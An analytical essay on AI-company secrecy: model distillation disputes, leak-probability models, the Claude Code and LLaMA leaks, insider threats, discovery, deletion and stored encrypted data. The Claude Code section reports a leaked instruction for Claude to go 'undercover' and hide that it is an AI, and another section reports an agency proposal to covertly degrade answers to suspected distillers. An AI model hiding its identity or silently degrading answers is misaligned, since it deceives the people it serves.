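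The dispute sharpened in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

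On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. It also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

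Some entries in the advisory's lists of models are questionable. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have had a later version in mind, but then their dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they do suggest some caution about the details.

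China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that four of the six companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to questions.

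In its earlier reply about K3, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry argued both that the accusations lacked evidence and that everyone distils anyway. The second argument has some force. Prominent American developers do build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) showed in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the Chinese companies had published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude at all. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

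### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The same official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. How much American companies could gain by stopping distillation depends on which account is right.

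The size of the gap between American and Chinese models cannot show whether copying took place. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI figures compiled before K3's release. American officials see a small gap as a sign of copying. The Chinese ministry cited the short time between American and Chinese releases as evidence against it, presumably because copying takes time. But collecting a few billion tokens need not take long, so a gap of several months could occur with or without copying.

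How much distillation helps depends on the stage of training. Interconnects doubted that it was crucial to the Chinese companies' success, because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The model has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers cannot replace them, and generating them takes up most of the computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

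Of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Interconnects argued that DeepSeek's share was too small to noticeably affect its next model, but that the combined total for the other two could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, so the real totals may be higher.

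Epoch AI tentatively guessed that a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could use distillation to narrow the gap several-fold, but not close it. A threefold saving, for example, would let the developer match a competitor with three times its computing power, but leave it behind the original rival by a factor of about three. One piece of evidence was Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of that process, so it doesn't explain the whole result.

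On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and money, but "core" seems too strong a word when these companies also have to run their own reinforcement learning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the agencies and said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That doesn't follow, because a model with good data and further training can overtake the model it learned from. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Sonnet had learned from versions of Opus inside the company.

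### Making answers harder to copy

Some companies reveal less of each answer. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it replies, and this text is valuable for training because it contains the steps as well as the result. OpenAI hides the full reasoning by default. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. The final answers can still be used for training. Hiding the reasoning also affects outside researchers, since some early research on reasoning relied on Gemini's, and makes it harder for customers to check the model's steps.

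Others restrict who can buy access. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using its most advanced models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in excluded countries. Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names, and a ban gives the company a clear reason to close the accounts it finds. Neither measure is fully effective. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service belonged to customers who should not have had access, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI concluded that Chinese companies had repeatedly got around regional restrictions.

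The agencies recommended that companies look for unusual patterns of use and share what they find with other AI companies and cloud providers, since one provider may see only a small part of a campaign. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. This could work well against a real distiller, but a company that mistakes an honest customer for one would be selling that customer worse answers without saying so.

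The most certain defence against distillation is not to sell the model, or to sell it only to a few trusted customers. Epoch AI noted that this would make it hard for developers with less computing power to keep up by distilling. The company would also lose much of its income. Interconnects did not expect any leading company to stop selling access to its models soon, and thought it close to impossible to prevent distillation completely while that access is on sale.

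## How leaks begin and why they cannot be undone

A secret gets out when somebody talks, copies a file or makes a mistake. The risk grows with the number of people who could do any of these things and the time they have to do it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) expressed this as a formula and used past scandals to estimate how often people leak. He developed it to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, but it applies equally well to an organisation with honest reasons for secrecy.

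### A formula for the chance of exposure

Grimes assumed that everyone involved wants to keep the secret and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it. The formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that a given person leaks it in a given year. The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year. The formula uses φ as a constant yearly rate of leaks.

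Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
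| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, φ for a group of 100 people is about 0.0004 a year, so the chance of exposure over ten years is 1 − exp(−0.004), or 0.4 percent. For 10,000 people, φ is about 0.04 and the ten-year chance is 33 percent. The FBI laboratory's rate is 60 times higher, which gives ten-year chances of 21 percent for 100 people and almost 100 percent for 10,000.

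The choice of rate greatly affects how many people can share a secret. If an organisation will accept a 5 percent chance of exposure over ten years, it can share the secret with about 1,250 people at the lowest rate and 21 at the highest.

Grimes corrected the paper five weeks after it appeared. The original formula is right only if the number of people stays the same. For a group whose members gradually die, it gave a chance of exposure that rose for a few decades and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced t × φ with the integral of φ over time, so the chance can no longer fall. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

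A smaller flaw is that φ is a probability, so it can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret. At the FBI rate, 10,000 people would produce about 2.5 leaks a year. The standard calculation for random events then gives a 91 percent chance of at least one leak in the first year, while Grimes's formula gives 60 percent. The two methods agree closely for small groups.

### Objections to the leak rates

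The estimates of p have bigger problems than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that they rest on only three cases, which have little in common and were all exposed. Nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets the exposed ones represent. A reader quoted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's values "completely unsupportable".

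Hagen also pointed out that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know a particular secret. Grimes deliberately overcounted by treating the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, because a larger N gives a lower p and so favours the conspirators. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Overcounting makes p too low, while omitting secrets that never came out makes it too high. Grimes thought the overcount was probably the larger error, but he could not measure either. The formula is therefore better for comparing a large group with a small one than for predicting when a given secret will come out.

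The model also assumes that people leak independently. But colleagues share grievances, managers and computer systems, so a single event may push several of them towards leaking at once. A hundred people who each have a 2 percent chance of leaking in a year create an 87 percent yearly risk only if they act independently. If they all leak together or not at all, the risk is 2 percent, but the leak is far worse. Grimes did consider one such link, in which a plot quickly removes its own members and panic among the rest could raise the leak rate. Dismissing employees might have a similar but milder effect.

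One leak is often not enough to expose a secret. Hagen recalled that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, but little changed until Snowden supplied proof. Hagen used this history to argue that Grimes had overestimated how easily secrets come out. It also suggests one way cheap copying has made exposure more likely, since it lets leakers supply thousands of original documents, which are much harder to dismiss than testimony alone.

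### The amount that one leaker can take

In Grimes's model, a secret is either safe or exposed. This works for a faked Moon landing, because one convincing document would expose the whole hoax. But an AI company has thousands of separate secrets, and the damage from a leak depends on how many are exposed at once.

The expected loss is the expected number of leaks, L, multiplied by the average amount taken in each. A leaker with a photocopier might copy the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, while one with a memory card can take a million pages. If the staff are as trustworthy as before, L stays the same, but the expected loss is about 140 times larger.

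For accidental leaks, the relevant number may be how often the organisation does something that could go wrong, rather than N. Suppose a company publishes 200 software updates a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a confidential file. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, even if every employee is perfectly discreet. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic accidentally published internal code with the same product in February 2025 and again in March 2026.

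### Are secrets lasting less long?

Grimes treated the leak rate as fixed, but the law professor Peter Swire argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets now come out sooner than they used to. A secret's half-life is his term for how long it typically lasts before exposure. Swire had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's leaks.

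If the half-life is T years, the share of secrets that survive for t years is 2^(−t/T). After five years, 87 percent of secrets survive if the half-life is 25 years, but only 31 percent if it is three years. Swire observed that the American classification system assumes secrets will last for decades. He asked what would follow if important ones often came out within months or a few years, but did not estimate a half-life.

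*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, Swire's preview of the paper in Just Security, gives three causes. The first is cheaper and more powerful computing, which helps outsiders publish leaks and piece together small clues. Intelligence agencies have long built a picture of a target from scattered facts, and now the public can do this to the agencies. For example, amateur astronomers around the world pool their observations to track spy satellites.

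Computing has also weakened newspapers as gatekeepers. An editor who receives a leak can decide not to print it, and a government can try to persuade or sue the paper. The New York Times had a story about warrantless wiretapping before the 2004 election but held it until December 2005. Reporters with Snowden's files also left out some material because they feared it would harm national security. But WikiLeaks showed that people could put huge numbers of files online without a newspaper, so persuading an editor may no longer stop a leak from being published.

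The second cause is the culture of the technologists agencies need to hire. Contractors who move from job to job have replaced many employees who stayed for 30 years, and some contractors list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn when looking for work. Swire found that nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 percent of its employees would.

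The third cause is a change in how agencies spy. During the Cold War, they mostly listened from outside Soviet territory to communications systems that the Western public didn't use. Now their targets use the same phones and software as everyone else, which gives insiders a stronger reason to reveal what the agencies are doing. Agencies also break into systems, whose owners may detect the intrusion. They once dealt with a few telephone monopolies, but now they need information from many young companies with no history of keeping government secrets.

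Swire's causes are plausible, but his evidence, like Grimes's, is weak because we can see recent leaks but not the secrets that have lasted. His main example, the 2015 theft of records on 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, shows that a very large breach can happen, but not how long a typical secret lasts. Governments also still rely on secrecy. Hathaway (2021), in *Secrecy's End*, described the American secrecy system as more sprawling, fast-growing and entrenched than ever. Swire and Hathaway could both be right, since a government can keep more secrets in total while each one lasts for less time.

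Of the three causes, computing applies most directly to AI companies. Culture applies in part. AI researchers change employers often, and many come from universities where people publish their results. But unlike most civil servants, they may also own shares that would lose value if a rival got the company's methods. The change in spying methods has only a loose parallel in AI. A company that sells software for customers to install puts part of its work on millions of computers it does not control, just as the agencies moved their work onto systems other people could inspect.

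In March 2026 Anthropic had two accidents within days that illustrate the point about gatekeepers. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first, the company left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful model called Mythos. Information Age's *Anthropic blames human error for Claude source code leak* reports that Anthropic, after hearing about the problem, told the magazine Fortune it had fixed it. Fortune still published the news about the model, but the company could end public access to the files. In the second accident, the person who found the files immediately made the discovery public.

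### The Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. It runs on the customer's computer and sends work to a Claude model in Anthropic's data centres. The software around the model, called a harness, sets which tools the model can use and which rules it should follow. Customers normally receive a compressed version of this software that is hard for people to read.

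On 31 March Anthropic uploaded version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that the release included a 59.8-megabyte file. The file was a source map, which links compressed code to the readable original so that developers can find bugs. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. At one gigabit a second, the source map takes about half a second to download.

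Chaofan Shou, a software engineer, quickly noticed the file. A post on X sharing access to the code had more than 21 million views within hours, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic confirms Claude code source leak, says no sensitive data exposed* (2026). In those hours, people also put copies on GitHub, the website where programmers share their projects, and began to analyse the code.

Anthropic said that human error had caused the leak and that the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that someone had not done a manual step in the release process correctly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The company withdrew the release, and the versions on npm now skip from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89.

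Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove the copies. Under an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a website a notice asking it to take down infringing material. GitHub stores each project in a repository, and anyone can make a linked copy of a public one, called a fork. According to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), since 2014 GitHub has disabled forks along with the original only if the notice explicitly includes them. But if a repository and its forks number more than 100, the owner only has to state that all or most of them infringe, and GitHub will disable them all.

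Anthropic had used this shortcut before. After Claude Code's source was first exposed in February 2025, Anthropic told GitHub that it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that most of them infringed. GitHub removed 438 repositories in response (GitHub, 2025). In 2026, it removed about 8,100 after a similar statement.

Anthropic's request covered far too many repositories. Developers reported receiving notices for forks of a different repository, which Anthropic had made public and which contained none of the leaked source. One fork contained only examples, documents and instructions for the tool. Cherny said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic cut its request to one repository and 96 forks, just over 1 percent of the original number. Some reports, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over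 8,000 times*, had treated the whole original figure as a count of leaked copies. The number of copies on GitHub is uncertain, and nobody can count those on private computers.

A programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages so that the information would stay available without the risk of a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). One rewrite, *Claw Code*, is mostly in Rust. According to its page, it reached 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, faster than any repository before it.

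Copyright offers little protection against a rewrite. It protects code only as written, so someone who studies how a program works and then writes something similar generally does not infringe, according to Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*. A close translation is riskier, as it would be with a novel. Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code may also have been weak. Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, and American courts do not grant copyright to works that a machine created on its own. The courts have not settled how much human involvement is enough. Trade-secret law can protect ideas as well as text, but generally only while they remain secret.

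The takedowns made the raw files harder to find. Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that they also made it harder for a competitor caught using the code to claim it had thought the code was free to use. But many people who wanted to study the code already had a copy.

A takedown also could not remove what readers had learned. The code contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Outside developers had already worked out a lot about how Claude Code works, so Axios considered the product plans the main new information. A rival can act on those plans from a one-paragraph summary, without a copy of the code.

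Some of the discoveries were embarrassing. One instruction appeared to tell Claude, in certain cases, to go "undercover" and not reveal that it was an AI when publishing code. Other code appeared to scan users' messages for swearing and signs of frustration, Scientific American reported. Swire had advised intelligence agencies to apply a "front-page test" by asking how each activity would look if a newspaper revealed it. The test is just as useful to a company whose internal instructions may become public by accident.

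### Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

Three years earlier, a much larger file had spread in a similar way. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

A leak within about a week is much faster than we would expect from Grimes's rates. If 1,000 researchers had already received the weights, the chance of a leak in any one week would be about 0.4 percent at the FBI laboratory's rate. One case cannot establish the true rate, but Grimes's estimates came from institutions whose staff risked their careers by leaking, while Meta was relying on strangers who had filled in a form.

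The files came to about 220 gigabytes, some 3,700 times the size of the Claude Code source map. At one gigabit a second they took half an hour to download, so their size deterred almost nobody. They spread by BitTorrent, where each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but BitTorrent has no central copy to remove. New people can still download the files as long as a few others keep complete copies and stay connected.

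The weights also soon became easier to use. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. It stored most of the model's numbers in four bits each, which reduced the model to about 4 gigabytes. Meta's licence still applied in law, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it on somebody's laptop.

Leaked model weights, source code and ideas remain usable whatever their owner does. By contrast, the owner of a leaked password can change it within minutes, which makes every stolen copy useless. The same is true of the digital keys that give programs access to a company's systems.

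### How quickly a leak loses its value

A company may not need to undo a leak if the information will soon be out of date. Anthropic replaced the leaked version of Claude Code almost immediately, and customers would have seen many of the unreleased features once the company launched them. The weights of the Claude models did not leak, so a competitor that copied the harness would still have to use its own model or pay for someone else's. Axios judged that the leak would not sink Anthropic.

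Ball considered the harness among the most sensitive things the company could have exposed, apart from the weights and user data, because rivals could compare it with their own code and improve their products. These views are compatible, since a few months' help with a product can be valuable to a competitor without ruining the company whose information leaked.

LLaMA lost its commercial value quickly too. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, and let most businesses use it for free. After that, few people had much reason to seek out the leaked files.

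A secret with a short useful life is also more likely to be kept for as long as it matters. At Grimes's lowest rate, a group of 10,000 people has a 4 percent chance of exposing a secret within one year, compared with 33 percent within ten years. At the FBI rate, the one-year chance is still 60 percent for that group, but only 2.4 percent for 100 people. If few people know a training technique, an AI company can therefore hope to protect it until it is obsolete.

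Information that helps an attacker may stay useful for longer. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems in the leaked code could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic can change those systems, but it must first find the exposed weaknesses. It could do much less about leaked weights. The 2023 LLaMA files work as well today as when they leaked, and they worry few people mainly because the models were never very capable. If the weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid leaked, they would be less valuable to competitors once a better model came out a year later. They would still be just as useful for attacking any grid that its operators had not yet secured.

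## How stored records become readable later

Meta's leaked weights were useful to anyone who downloaded them, but other copies are almost useless at first because there is too much text to read or the text is encrypted. People keep them anyway because storage is so cheap, and the copies become dangerous if the text later becomes easy to read.

Suppose a company's 2,000 employees each write 50 messages of 20 words every working day. At 250 working days a year, they write 2.5 billion words in five years. The text fills about 15 gigabytes of flash memory, which costs less than $2 at 2026 prices. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to read it all, which would cost more than $4 million at a salary of $50,000. A language model could process the same text for under $17,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, the running cost RAND gave for 2024. A secret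 worth $100,000 to a thief was therefore fairly safe in this archive only until such models existed.

People have been able to search text for keywords for decades, but a thief searching stolen records this way has to know which words to look for, and an outsider may not know a project's code name. A language model can search the records for the answer to an ordinary question, such as which training experiments failed and why. It may miss things or get them wrong, so the thief would still have to check the results.

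### OpenAI's code and research notes

OpenAI's large code repository, which AI agents can now sift through, is an archive of this kind. In the November 2026 report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters' five sources said that OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. Staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and some took them to the board.

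OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. This is a good answer for the weights but a less complete one for algorithmic insights, because engineers who keep a technique's code in a restricted repository may still discuss the technique in a chat channel. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

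Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, reached the repository in less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two serious flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and one of those accounts led to the code. They proposed a single harmless change and stopped without reading any source code. Because people can connect ChatGPT accounts to other services, the researchers thought they could in theory have reached Slack messages and emails too.

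Programmers get more help from an AI agent that can see the whole codebase, and new staff learn faster if they can look up old discussions. But a company can't easily make its records searchable for employees alone, because anyone who takes over an employee's account can search them too.

### The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan

An insider can obtain secrets without taking over anyone's account. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, over a recorder hidden in a conference room. No court has ruled on the allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

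The criminal complaint alleges that, before someone installed the recorder on about 28 September, Alfozan asked a "productivity tool" many questions about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and about where its leaders met outside partners. The BBC's account of the complaint, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), dates the questions from 17 August to 16 September and quotes one as "can you list today's meeting in this room". The court filing about his search for documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia alleges that he also used the staff AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

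Details such as how many people a room holds or who has booked it on Tuesday would rarely be worth stealing on their own, and hundreds of employees may know them. Someone who combined them could work out where and when to listen. An engineer could once have collected the same facts by asking colleagues, but they might have wondered why the engineer was asking.

Prosecutors also asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody. In their memo, they alleged that he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI job. They also alleged that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly to Saudi Arabia after his arrest, according to Goudsward and Soni (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI employee accused of planting device appears to have Saudi backing*.

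His lawyer, William Pernik, said Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from citizenship. Pernik also said Alfozan had bought his family tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the couple planned to spend his parental leave there. The judge refused to release him. Prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi*).

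In November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, because a company has many other kinds of confidential files.

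Stored records also helped the investigators. Prosecutors could read and date the questions to the productivity tool because it had logged them. The complaint also cites prompts about building and hiding a recorder, from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife that allegedly shared identifiers with his own. If the companies had erased these logs every evening, they would have left less for an intruder to find but also less evidence for the FBI.

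### Emails and chat logs in court

People who sue a company in an American court can obtain its records through discovery, a process in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A judge can enforce these demands.

Old records can become more dangerous because they become more valuable, even if they are no easier to read. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. Court exhibits revealed emails that the founders had exchanged between 2015 and 2018. In January 2026 the court also unsealed private notes that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had written in 2017. OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory when he wrote them, and few outsiders would have paid to read its founders' thoughts on how to organise it. By 2026 the records were evidence in a dispute over one of the most valuable companies in the world.

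Lawsuits have also affected ChatGPT's users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted conversation logs, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers objected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

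On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data. OpenAI called the order an invasion of privacy and appealed to the district judge, who let it stand. The duty to preserve newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

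The publishers then asked to see 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million instead. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. But the publishers had a reason to want the irrelevant ones too, because they needed the total to work out how often copying happened. At one minute per conversation, reading the whole sample would take a person 167 working years, so the lawyers have to rely on software. Twenty years ago, the amount of reading might have been a good argument for a smaller sample.

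Removing names only partly protects users. Someone who asks for help with a letter may paste in their address, employer and medical history, and software that removes such details can miss some. The court also restricted who could see the logs. This reduces the risk, but the publishers' lawyers and experts now have to guard conversations that previously only OpenAI held.

Public remarks can be as useful to an opponent as private records. In September 2026, news outlets argued that OpenAI and Microsoft executives' remarks about AI training undermined the companies' copyright defence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* (2026).

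### Deletion schedules and lost evidence

Many companies respond to these risks with a deletion schedule, which automatically erases records after a set time. If the company with 2,000 employees kept its messages for 90 days instead of five years, its archive would shrink from 2.5 billion words to about 120 million. That would leave about a twentieth as much for an intruder to steal or an opponent in court to demand.

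Schedules for deleting records are ordinarily legal. In 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron. Andersen's staff had shredded documents as an investigation approached. The justices noted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may normally tell staff to follow them.

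The main objection to deletion is that it destroys evidence. American law therefore requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a judge finds that the company deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or can decide the case against it.

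Google automatically deleted many of its employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats. In December 2023, he told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. Epic won, but it is not known how much the instruction contributed.

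A deletion can also become an issue in a lawsuit. In 2022 OpenAI erased two collections of books. Authors who later sued the company said the books came from a pirate library called Library Genesis, and they wanted to know why OpenAI had erased them. OpenAI's internal discussion of the deletion had survived in Slack. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

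Even a message designed to disappear may leave a copy behind. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, sent independent board members a 52-page memo he had written criticising the chief executive, Sam Altman. Elon Musk's lawyers had a copy of the memo when they questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and he told them he had sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

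For an AI company, strict deletion would also erase warnings. Employees complained about OpenAI's security years before Reuters wrote about it, and an inquiry into an accident with a model might need discussions just as old. A sensible schedule would therefore erase casual chat within months but keep test results, release decisions and safety complaints for many years. Someone would have to sort the records, and managers would be tempted to classify an embarrassing complaint as casual chat. The records kept would also be among the most useful to a thief.

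### Harvest now, decrypt later

A deletion schedule does not remove copies that an outsider has already made. Encryption is supposed to make those copies useless, but that protection may not last. "Harvest now, decrypt later" means storing encrypted data today in the hope of reading it when the encryption can be broken.

Intelligence agencies were storing messages they could not yet read long before disks were cheap. During the Second World War, the US Army collected encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices abroad, and in 1943 it began trying to read them in a project later called Venona. The cipher would have been unbreakable if the Soviets had used each page of key only once, but they had reused some pages. American codebreakers made their first important progress in 1946. By 1949, messages from the war had helped identify Klaus Fuchs as a spy, four years after he gave notes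 on the plutonium bomb to Harry Gold. The project continued until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages, a small fraction of those collected.

Storage now costs much less. Recording everything on a busy connection of 10 gigabits a second for a year would take about 39,000 terabytes of disk space, which would cost about $2 million at 2026 prices. An agency could afford this for a few important connections. An eavesdropper who records only one gigabyte a day of an office's email needs $18 of disk space a year. The hard part is getting access to the cable or the network equipment.

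The amount of encrypted traffic that governments keep is unknown, because recording a connection does not disturb it. The best public evidence is a set of NSA rules that the Guardian published in 2013 from Snowden's files. The rules allowed the agency to keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking, even though it had to destroy some other material after a few years. Other governments have the same incentive. This evidence shows that agencies consider old encrypted data worth keeping, but not that any of them has recorded a particular AI company's traffic.

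### Why new encryption cannot protect old recordings

When someone opens a secure website, their computer and the site's server first agree on a key, which they then use to encrypt everything else they send. They have to agree on it over a connection that others may be watching. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for doing this in 1976.

Both computers start with two public numbers, 23 and 5. The first computer chooses a secret number, 6. It calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The second computer chooses 15 as its secret, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. The first computer then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. Each divides its result by 23 and takes the remainder. Both get 2, which is their shared key.

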